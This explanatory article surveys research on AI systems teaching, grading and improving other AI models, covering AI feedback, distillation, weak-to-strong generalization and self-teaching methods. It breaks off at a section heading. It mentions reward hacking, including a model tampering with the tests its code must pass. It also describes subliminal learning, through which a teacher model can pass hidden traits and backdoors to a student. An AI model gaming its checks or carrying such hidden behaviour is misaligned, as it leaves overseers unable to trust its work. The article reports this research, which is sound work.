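# Can AI systems teach, maintain and improve AI better than people can?

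## The three jobs people do for AI systems: teaching, maintaining and research

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have always depended on human labour. People teach them by supplying examples and grading their attempts, maintain their code and computers, and do the research that makes the next systems better. AI systems now do part of each job. They grade the answers of other systems, repair software and run experiments on how to train AI. Whether they can do this work as well as people, or better, matters to the technical workers who earn their living from it. It also matters for the pace of AI progress, because systems that are good at improving AI could speed up the development of their successors.

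### How people build and run a language model

In this field, a model is a neural network, a very large formula whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Training changes the weights to improve those probabilities.

Bulk training, or pre-training, comes first. A program feeds the network passages from an enormous collection of text, compares its prediction for each word with the actual word, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right word more likely. After weeks or months on thousands of chips, the network has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming. Before AI could help, people had written nearly all of the text, mostly with no thought of training a machine. Engineers wrote the programs that gathered it and removed duplicates and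 junk. Someone also had to watch the run and restart it from a saved copy when chips failed or training became unstable.

The network can now continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Post-training makes it follow instructions, reason and behave as its developer intends. In the classic method, hired workers write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Workers then compare pairs of the model's own answers and mark the better one. A second network learns to predict those marks, and its prediction serves as the reward, a score used in reinforcement learning to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. In mathematics and programming, an answer key or a set of software tests can supply the reward instead, though people used to write those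 too. Any such score only approximates what the designers want, so training can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended work, for instance by tampering with the tests its code must pass.

People then tested the model by writing exam questions, grading the answers a program could not grade, and deliberately attacking the model to find harmful behaviour. Managers read the results and decided whether to release the model.

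Releasing a model means copying its weights onto servers and surrounding them with ordinary software. Part of that software is the harness, or scaffold, which gives the model its instructions, its memory and tools such as a web browser or a terminal for running code. A model that acts over many steps through a harness is an agent. Software engineers wrote the harness, and other engineers kept the servers running.

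Engineers cannot fix a model's mistake by finding a faulty line of code, as they would in ordinary software, because the model's behaviour is spread across its weights. They either change the harness (the software around the model) to work around the fault, or post-train the model again on new examples, which people have had to write.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how work changed at the company, which makes the Claude models. From 2021 to 2023, its staff wrote code and documents as people at any technology company did. They then began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025, agents wrote and edited whole files, and by mid-2026 they were running code and handing hours of work to other agents.

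These steps involve three jobs: teaching, maintaining and research. Teaching means supplying the examples, scores and corrections that a model learns from. The person or model that supplies them is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Training a student on the outputs of a teacher model is called distillation. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information, such as feedback on a mistake it made. Maintaining means looking after the code, the training runs, the servers and the data pipelines, which are the programs that collect, clean and deliver training data. Research means deciding what to try and then testing it. This takes experiment compute, which is the computing power used to try out ideas rather than to train the final model.

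Job titles do not match these three jobs. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes two roles at the leading companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and share out computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them from crashing, fix bugs and collect datasets. A research engineer is therefore teaching when generating a dataset and maintaining when keeping a training run from crashing.

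How much of AI research a machine could take over depends partly on how much of it is labour rather than inspired choice. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) describes the everyday work as a loop in which researchers enlarge some part of a system that performs well, see what breaks, engineer a fix and enlarge it again. Ideas like the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, come along only occasionally. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to automate the whole process soon. Some participants in Toner's workshop would accept his description but not the conclusion he draws from it. They suspected that the tasks AI now does are unusually easy to specify and check, so that fast progress on them leads only to the next obstacle.

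### Two predictions about who would do the work

Nine years ago many people expected AI to create these jobs for humans. In *The Jobs That Artificial Intelligence Will Create*, Wilson, Daugherty and Morini-Bianzino (2017) used a study by the consulting firm Accenture of more than 1,000 large companies already using or testing AI to predict new, "uniquely human" work for trainers, explainers and sustainers. Trainers would teach systems how to perform; for example, an "empathy trainer" would teach a digital assistant to respond with compassion. Explainers would make the decisions of opaque systems clear to managers, and sustainers would check that systems kept working fairly and safely. Sustainers were needed, they argued, because fewer than a third of companies surveyed had high confidence in the fairness and auditability of their AI systems, and fewer than half in their safety (excerpted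 in Job Market Monitor, 2017). A later book by Daugherty and Wilson gave a longer list of jobs, from which Fox (2018), in *Will your kids be ready for these jobs*, highlighted personality trainers and "data hygienists".

A survey of companies can show that they need such people, but not that machines will never be able to do those jobs. In a comment under the 2017 article, one reader asked whether AI would become its own trainer, and to some extent it has. As Toner and colleagues describe, developers now use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, tasks that once needed human judgement. Another commenter noticed that the forecast had left out the researchers and developers who build the systems.

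The contrary prediction is much older. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The same reasoning applies to teaching and maintaining AI, since both are largely intellectual work.

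The deduction is hard to fault because the conclusion follows mostly from the definition. A machine that is better than everyone at everything is also better at designing machines. But existing systems are better than people at some parts of the design work and worse at others, and the argument doesn't cover such systems. It also doesn't establish how large each round of improvement would be, a question that mathematical models of compounding address.

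A middle position holds that machines will take the routine work and leave people the ideas. Good made a similar division, giving computers the advantage in speed and accuracy and people the advantage in imagination. The researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) still divided the work this way. They all expected the next five years of automation to centre on coding and debugging, with forming hypotheses and analysing results to come later. Within half that time, the division had become less clear. By the end of November 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), AI systems were proposing and testing their own ideas in some projects, while people still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

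### Four meanings of "self-improvement"

Much confusion in this subject comes from the phrase "the AI system improved itself", which may describe any of four quite different events.

The mildest is a better answer from an unchanged model. *Beyond Self-Consistency*, a paper of November 2026, sets out a clean case. The model receives a question $q$ and produces a first answer $a_1$. It then receives the question again together with that answer, and writes a new one, and so on:

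$$a_{k+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, a_k)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and the formula means that the model samples its next answer given the question and the latest attempt. Later answers tend to be better, but the weights never change, so the model is the same after the session as it was before. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) nonetheless calls this "recursive self-improvement", alongside a second procedure that trains the model on its refined answers.

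An agent can go further by making a lasting change to another agent's harness, rewriting its instructions, tool-calling code or retry rules. The weights stay fixed, and the new harness remains in place for the next task. The gains are real but seem limited. *SIA* (2026), a paper on combining harness and weight changes, reports that the edits mostly tidy up the software engineering and rarely yield reasoning about the subject that the underlying model could not have produced under any prompt. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that an auditor who checks only whether the model has changed will miss these edits.

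Training in the ordinary sense makes lasting changes to a model's weights, and it can raise the limit on what the model can do. For example, the model might train on its own successful solutions. This usually happens in a separate phase before release. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, uses "test-time training" for training that changes the weights while the model is in use.

These changes do not necessarily make the system better at improving AI. A model that retrains itself to play stronger chess has new weights but may be no better at inventing training methods. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the original meaning of "recursive self-improvement" to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in the 2000s reserved the term for gains in a system's ability to improve, as opposed to its performance on tasks. According to the newsletter Turing Post (2026), a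 model that writes a useful training script has contributed to AI development, but showing that the script made the next round of development more effective takes further evidence, and showing that the process can continue without people directing it takes still more.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or designs its successor, and the improved system does the next round. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for a loop made up of people, agents, automated graders and computers, not only a single program rewriting its own code, as long as the gains from one cycle feed the next.

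Some sources use "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly than this, and others more broadly. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute use it to mean full automation, with no human in the process. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to AI speeding up AI research. Recursive self-improvement is already under way in the Axios sense, but Anthropic wrote of its own stricter sense in June 2026, "We are not there yet". The broader and less loaded term is research and development (R&D) automation, which means AI systems doing work that people used to do in developing AI.

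### Which tasks, and better than whom

Measuring how far that automation has gone requires a list of the work. The research group Epoch AI proposed one in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), with more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations. O\*NET's nearest entry describes the researcher's work in phrases like analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which is too vague to show what machines have taken over. The run phase in Epoch AI's list includes much of the maintaining job, such as watching training runs and fixing them when they go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service to users stable.

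The authors rate each task from 0 to 5 using their own judgement, and they call the ratings quite subjective. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The list of tasks also reflects how people work today. A team of AI agents might not need a memo summarising the key results, in which case failing to automate memo-writing would not slow them down.

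Even for a single task, "outperform" can mean several things. A machine may produce better work, equal work sooner, or somewhat worse work at a hundredth of the price. Code that a model writes in two minutes may not save any time if an engineer needs an hour to check it. Many studies measure uplift, which is how many times as much a person produces with AI as without it. Uplift can be high even when the AI depends completely on the person.

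Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, uses farming to make that last point in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026). Without tractors and other machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people they would fall by 100%, because nobody would operate the machines. Cotra therefore defines three milestones by what would happen if the people left. At adequacy, the machines could make at least slow progress alone. At parity, losing the AI would slow the work more than losing all the humans. At supremacy, the work would go faster without people, as in chess, where a human partner now only slows a computer down. In April 2026 Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached even adequacy and expected that agents left to themselves would get stuck within weeks, but would not have been very surprised to learn that it had already reached that milestone.

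Whether an AI system does better than people can depend on which people it is compared with. A model that ranks answers more reliably than a hurried contractor may still do worse than a physician on medical questions. Clark cites two tests with very different human baselines. In one, an AI system tries to make a small training program run faster, and the baseline is the speedup a skilled researcher would achieve in four to eight hours. In the other, PostTrainBench, an agent post-trains a small model, and the baseline is the version released by the model's developer, which a professional team produced. In spring 2026 the best AI systems beat the researcher baseline by more than ten times on the first test but scored about half as well as the professional teams on PostTrainBench.

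## Experiments in which one AI system teaches another

Of teaching, maintaining and improving AI, teaching is the easiest to test under controlled conditions. Researchers can train one copy of a model with scores or lessons from people and another copy with scores or lessons from an AI system, then compare the two. In some experiments the AI teacher grades the student model's answers, and in others it writes answers for the student to imitate.

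### How AI feedback trains a model

Training on AI feedback follows the classic method of post-training, except that a language model replaces the hired rater. For example, a student model asked to summarise a long post writes two summaries, $a$ and $b$. Another model, the AI rater, reads the post and both summaries and answers "1" or "2" to indicate which is better. It assigns a probability to each answer, so researchers can record a degree of preference, whereas a person would usually just pick one. Models often favour an answer because of its position, so researchers ask in both orders and use the average as the preference label. If the rater gives $a$ a probability of 0.96 when $a$ comes first and 0.84 when $b$ comes first, the label is 0.90.

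A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict such labels. It gives every answer a single number $r$, and the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted preference:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If the reward model first scores $a$ at 1.2 and $b$ at 0.4, it predicts a probability of $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$ that $a$ is better. The label was 0.90, so training raises $r_a$ and lowers $r_b$. The prediction matches the label once the gap between the scores reaches about 2.2. The network can't fit each of many thousands of pairs separately, so it has to learn general features of a good summary.

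In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the student writes a new summary and the reward model scores it 2.0. If the student's summaries of this post usually score 1.5, the new one is 0.5 better than expected, and training makes its words slightly more likely. A summary that scored 1.1 would become less likely. To limit reward hacking, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the student drifts far from its original behaviour.

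*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced this use of AI feedback at Anthropic, replacing human raters only for judgements about harm. The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. The model answered, criticised its answer against a written principle, and rewrote it, up to four times per request. Anthropic fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewrites. This new model then wrote pairs of answers, and an AI rater picked the less harmful of each pair, again following a principle. Under one principle, the rater had to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

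People still wrote the 16 principles, the sample critiques and 42,496 of the provoking requests. They also supplied all 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness, which Anthropic mixed with 182,831 AI comparisons on harm to train one reward model. A short list of rules replaced the tens of thousands of human verdicts on harm. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the rules in an ad hoc way for research.

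Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harm labels. That comparison is a little unfair to the human raters, because Anthropic had collected their labels under older instructions, and they had tended to reward evasive answers. For the final test, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explains its objection over one that dodges the question, so the assistant trained on human labels had learned a standard that Anthropic no longer wanted. The mismatch also suggests an advantage of AI feedback. A developer who changes the standard can rewrite a principle and run the AI rater again, but would have to collect new human labels.

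### AI raters against human raters

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, directly compared models trained on human preference labels with models trained on AI labels for the same kinds of material. The trained models were copies of the smallest PaLM 2 model, and the largest PaLM 2 model produced the AI labels. People who had not done any of the labelling then judged the trained models' output on three tasks.

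| Task | What the judges measured | Taught with human labels | Taught with AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | How often they preferred the student to the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | How often they preferred the student to the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | Share of answers they rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The judges preferred the AI-taught student to the human-taught one 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, which is a tie. Some of the students' gain over the starting model came from writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their win rates against that model on summaries to 61% with human labels and 59% with AI labels, so the two students were still tied.

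Lee and colleagues put the cost of a label at $0.06 for an AI rater and $0.67 for a person. The AI figure uses GPT-4's 2023 prices, and the human figure uses the list price of Google's labelling service. Neither includes the cost of training raters or setting up the system. Even so, the AI was clearly the cheaper teacher, and it was about as good as people on summaries and helpful dialogue and better on harmless dialogue. Lee and colleagues still consider trained human experts the gold standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment.

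The AI rater agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs, while people agree with one another on roughly 73 to 77%. The 78% is somewhat inflated, because Lee and colleagues tested the AI only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. The rater's size also mattered a lot. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 63% of pairs, and 56% of the time it chose the summary in the same position after the two were swapped. Yet judges still preferred the model trained on its ratings to the starting model 68% of the time. Evidently, a rater that is wrong quite often can still be a useful teacher, provided that its errors are not all in the same direction.

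The models in that experiment are long obsolete. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers later used AI raters to evaluate finished models and, more recently, to score answers against a rubric, a written checklist of what a good answer contains. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no answer key. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes AI rating in a production system. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair of answers four times, with the two answers in random order, and the company kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

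*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of these methods from a statistical perspective, treats an AI's preference as a cheap but biased estimate of a human's. It cites new work that combines many AI labels with a few good human labels and gives conditions under which the mixture recovers what people want. Lee and colleagues tried a simple mixture in 2023 and found no gain over human labels alone. The statistical framing is useful, but it judges raters by their agreement with people, so by that measure no machine can be a better rater than people. Comparing the student models after training avoids this limit.

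### Learning from a stronger model's answers

A grade only ranks answers that the student has already managed to write. Distillation gives the student a complete worked answer. For a question $q$ and a teacher's answer made up of words $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the student's training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student with weights $\theta$. In words, the student learns to find each next word of the teacher's answer likely. If it gives the teacher's next word a probability of 0.25, that word adds 1.39 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts this to 0.69.

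DeepSeek tested how much smaller models gain from being taught by a larger one. It had first trained a large model, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning on questions whose final answers could be checked automatically, with no worked solutions from people. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A more polished successor, R1, then produced 800,000 examples for smaller models to learn from.

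The test compared two models with 32 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen family. The first was trained only by reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps, and scored 47.0% on the AIME. The second was trained only to imitate R1's examples and scored 72.6%, which was 7.2 points below R1's own score of 79.8%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the first model scored 40.2% and the second 57.2%.

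A small student model therefore did far better with a strong teacher than with practice using an answer key. Using the teacher was also cheaper, but only because DeepSeek had already paid to train it, with its 671 billion weights. The experiment does not compare a machine teacher with a human one. DeepSeek reports that students of strong models consistently beat students of human-written data, but the scores it gives in support compare its students with other companies' chatbots. Its explanation, that people who write out solutions tend to omit the checking and second thoughts a model needs to learn, is still plausible.

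Distillation is also limited as a means of progress because it spreads an ability that some model already has. DeepSeek concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

Distillation has become an international dispute because it lets developers catch up cheaply. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). Chinese officials defended the practice as a standard technique (Reuters, November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*). One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.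 It is not always easy to separate deliberate distillation from indirect learning. DeepSeek acknowledges in its report that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have taught its base model indirectly, but denies deliberately adding such answers in the last phase of pre-training.

### Teachers trained to explain

R1 learned to solve problems, and its usefulness as a teacher was a by-product. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a model for teaching itself. Their teacher, built at the Japanese company Sakana AI, has only 7 billion weights. It receives each problem together with the correct solution, as a schoolteacher might, and has to write an explanation that leads from one to the other. Its reward is

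$$r = r^{\text{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\text{KL}}$$

The term $r^{\text{SS}}$ is high when a student model that has read the explanation assigns high probability to the correct solution. With this term alone, the teacher could earn a high reward by repeating the solution inside the explanation. To discourage this, $r^{\text{KL}}$ measures how far each step departs from a likely continuation for a student given only the question, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. To score well on both terms, an explanation has to reach the answer in steps that the student could have taken.

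Cetin and colleagues compared these explanations with edited reasoning from R1, a model nearly a hundred times as large. They trained students on the same problems and averaged their scores over the AIME and two other tests of mathematics and science. With 17,000 examples, a student of 7 billion weights averaged 49.5 with the small teacher and 46.6 with R1. A student of 32 billion weights, much larger than the small teacher, averaged 73.2 with that teacher and 71.5 with R1. The gap for the larger student was wider with only 1,000 examples, when it averaged 71.4 with the small teacher and 65.6 with R1.

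Some of these margins are small. With 17,000 examples, the small teacher's lead on the AIME was one problem out of the year's 30 for each student. A follow-up experiment is more persuasive. Cetin and colleagues generated 16 explanations for every problem, ranked them by the reward, and trained 16 students, one on the explanations at each rank. Students with higher-ranked explanations did better, with a correlation above 0.89, so the reward does seem to measure teaching quality.

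This is the best evidence here that an AI teacher can be better as well as cheaper, though it was compared with another AI system rather than with people. The small teacher was also given the solutions, which R1 had to work out. That is a fair advantage for a teacher, but it limits the method to problems that a person or a machine has already solved. Within that limit, the teacher's skill carried over to a number puzzle absent from its training, where its explanations produced a better student than reinforcement learning on the puzzle itself did.

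### Lessons written by people

Fewer studies directly compare AI-written and human-written lessons, and the newer ones show no clear winner. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) fine-tuned several models on about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of either real or machine-made text. A small Llama model scored 32.7% on a mathematics test before this training, 33.0% after training on real text and 34.2% after training on machine-made text. On school arithmetic, a larger Llama scored 86.2% with real text and 86.1% with machine-made text. Differences this small, after so little training, suggest that the two kinds of text work about equally well.

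In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the starting model had learned to summarise by imitating summaries that people had written. After the model was trained further on preference labels, the judges preferred its summaries to the original human ones about 80% of the time, whether the labels had come from people or from an AI.

People may remain better teachers of AI in skills where they still outperform it. *TeachLM* (2025) measured a gap between leading models and human tutors in how they conduct a lesson, then fine-tuned models on records of real tutoring. The models improved on all six measures, for example by talking less and asking more open-ended questions. Most of the tests used a simulated student, and the team ran the small human checks itself. The study did not train a comparison group on AI-written tutoring, so it shows that training on human tutoring helped, but not that it was necessary.

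### Weak teachers and strong students

If a student could never surpass its teacher, people could not teach a model that was better than they were, and an AI teacher could never produce a student better than itself. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model standing in for the human teacher. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, mistakes included. A much larger model learned from those labels. Another copy of the large model learned from correct answers, to show what it could do with a perfect teacher. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student closes:

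$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, a copy of the student trained on correct answers gets 90%, and the student trained by the teacher gets 75%. The student has then recovered $(75-60)/(90-60) = 0.5$, or half, of the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that only reproduced its teacher's answers would score 0 on this measure.

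The students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when taught by a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. Burns and colleagues explain that a large model has already learned a great deal from bulk text, and the weak labels mainly indicate which of its abilities to use.

The student also learned some of the teacher's mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell as it began to fit the faulty labels. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even where the teacher disagrees. Recovery on the language tasks rose to nearly 80%. In chess puzzles, using a series of models of increasing size, each teaching the next, worked better than having the smallest teach the largest directly.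 *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) broadly supports these findings with a theoretical analysis. It finds that the student's error depends on how accurate the weak teacher is and how well the teacher's confidence matches its accuracy, and that too much training on the teacher's labels does harm.

The result for human teachers is mixed. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, recovery was only about 10%, which would put the student in the example above at 63%. Developers rely on human judgement most for this task, and neither remedy closed the gap. Burns and colleagues also warn that their set-up may be too easy. GPT-4 was trained on countless examples of people doing these tasks well, but nobody will have written examples of an ability that no person has. A large model has also learned human habits of thought in detail, so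 it might copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copied those of a small network.

This evidence suggests that people can teach a model more capable than they are when they only need to point to something it already knows, but would struggle when the lesson depends on their own judgement of quality. Handing the teaching to a weak AI does not remove these limits, because they apply to it too. Researchers have since set AI agents to work on the problem.

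### Inherited errors and hidden traits

An AI teacher can pass its faults on to every student it trains. Lee and colleagues warn that an AI rater's biases may enter the preference labels and grow stronger during reinforcement learning. Human raters have biases too, but they differ from one another in ways that copies of a single AI rater do not. Some biases have simple remedies. Asking the rater to compare each pair of answers in both orders addresses position bias, and DeepSeek matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that its reward model would not learn to favour long ones.

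Reward hacking is harder to prevent. When Bai and colleagues trained their assistant for too long, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases of comfort to its replies, because the reward model gave such replies high scores. DeepSeek found that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. It therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final stage, and relied on fixed rules for mathematics and code. DeepSeek also got reliable scores from a language model that compared short answers with a known correct one. The problem is worst in tasks such as creative writing, which have no correct answer to compare against, and DeepSeek still used human-written examples for them.

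In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a failure with no obvious counterpart in human teaching. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student often named the teacher's favourite animal when asked for its own, an effect they called subliminal learning. This worries developers because neither a person nor a program reading the lists would find anything to remove.

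The 2026 research disputes how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to a common shortcut in fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the model's original weights $W_0$ alone and trains a small addition:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, $\alpha$ scales the addition, and the rank $r$ limits its complexity. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. A Qwen model named the wolf 9% of the time before training and 50% afterwards, but only 13% when they removed the system prompt used in training.

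They conclude that the channel is fragile, but with a different prompt, used in both training and testing, the wolf's share reached 98%. That result raises some concern because developers often keep the same prompt from training to use. Cloud and colleagues had also reliably found the effect in GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

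*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds a more regular mechanism, in which the trait corresponds to a single direction in the model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it reads). Pushing the teacher along that direction while it wrote number lists made students trained on those lists name the cat about 20 times as often as the original model. Removing the direction from the training data stopped the transfer. Both results held across several LoRA settings. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that the signal depends on accidental details of the teacher's weights rather than on meaning. Its evidence is that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student strengthened the transfer, by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model.

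This would explain why the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. Choosing a teacher from another family is therefore a sensible precaution, but it does not always prevent transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a recent case of transfer between different models when the teacher's lessons covered a wide range of subjects. Testing the student only for the teacher's known quirks can also miss what it has picked up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used 30 favourite colours and found that a student could pick up a colour related to the teacher's favourite instead of the favourite itself.

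A teacher model can also pass on more serious traits than a preference for an animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that researchers have transmitted abilities and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. The paper extends the effect beyond text and offers a way to identify the acquired trait without access to the training data. The method compares the change in the student's weights with directions that represent particular words in the original model. An auditor could use it to check what a student had learned even if every training example looked harmless.

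## Experiments in which a model teaches itself

A teacher normally knows something the student does not. When one model is both teacher and student, it is not obvious where new knowledge could come from. If the model trains on its own wrong answer, it only becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

A model can learn from its own attempts because a good solution is often easier to recognise than to find. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while solving it may take an hour. If a model solves a problem once in twenty attempts and can pick out the attempt that worked, training on that attempt makes it more likely to succeed next time. But Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Adapting Language Models* that methods in which a model grades itself are limited by the model's ability to evaluate answers.

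A checker outside the model removes that limit. Running a program, for example, produces an output that the model may have been unable to predict. An error message gives even more information. A model that reads it can often identify the mistake, so it performs better as the teacher than it did as the student, even though its weights have not changed.

### How an automatic checker supplies the reward

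A common way to learn from a checker is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several programs for the same problem, and a computer runs each one against a set of tests. A program that passes earns a reward of 1, and one that fails earns 0. Training then compares each reward $r_i$ with the average for the group of $G$ programs:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

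If two of eight programs pass, the average is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 and becomes more likely, while each failure scores −0.25 and becomes less likely.

Such a reward is reliable if the tests are good, but it is crude, as Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Every word of a failed program gets the same −0.25, even in the lines that were right. If all eight programs fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method also needs a large supply of problems, which usually come from people.

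### Problems that a model sets itself

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model sets its own problems instead of getting them from people. It writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output, so the model can set a problem without knowing the answer. The model attempts three kinds of problem, all checked by Python: predicting the output from the program and the input, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

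The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. If $\bar r$ is the share of its attempts at a problem that succeed, the reward for having set it is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model tries each problem eight times. The reward is 0.875 for setting a problem it solves once, 0.5 for one it solves four times, and zero for one it always or never solves. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward for problems the model can only just solve. As the model improves, the reward for a given problem falls, so the model has to set harder ones. The process began with one program that returns its input unchanged.

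A coding model with 7 billion weights from the Qwen family raised its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 this way. The best comparison model trained on human-selected problems averaged 48.6. In mathematics alone, the self-taught model gained 15.2 points without training on the subject, reaching 39.1, but two models trained on human-selected mathematics problems scored 41.6 and 45.8. The comparison is loose because other groups built the other models, some from different starting points.

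### Training notes that a model writes for itself

Zweiger and colleagues tested self-teaching on facts instead of puzzles. They wanted a model to absorb a passage into its weights so that it could answer questions without the text in its prompt. In their method, SEAL, the model reads the passage and writes several sets of notes, mostly lists of things the passage implies. A program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on each set and then quizzes the copy. The notes that produced the best score become examples for training the model to write notes, so over many passages it gets better at writing notes it can learn from.

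Fine-tuning on the passage itself gave 33.5% correct answers, and fine-tuning on the trained model's notes gave 47.0%. Notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%. The 0.7-point lead is too small to show that a model's own notes are better. But a small model that had practised writing notes for itself matched a much stronger model that had not. This fits the earlier finding that a model can learn to teach separately from learning to solve problems.

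In a second experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion weights chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, including how to vary the examples and how fast to learn. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its choices (29 of 40, with five choices for each of eight test puzzles) led to a correct answer, up from 20%. Settings that human researchers had tuned did even better, but the comparison favoured the humans because Zweiger and colleagues had kept only puzzles that well-chosen settings of this kind could solve.

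SEAL also gives the model little freedom in how it changes itself. In both SEAL and a follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model supplies only training data and settings, and people set the method that turns these into new weights. The follow-up notes that a model could in principle write any procedure for modifying itself.

### Feedback that turns the student into a teacher

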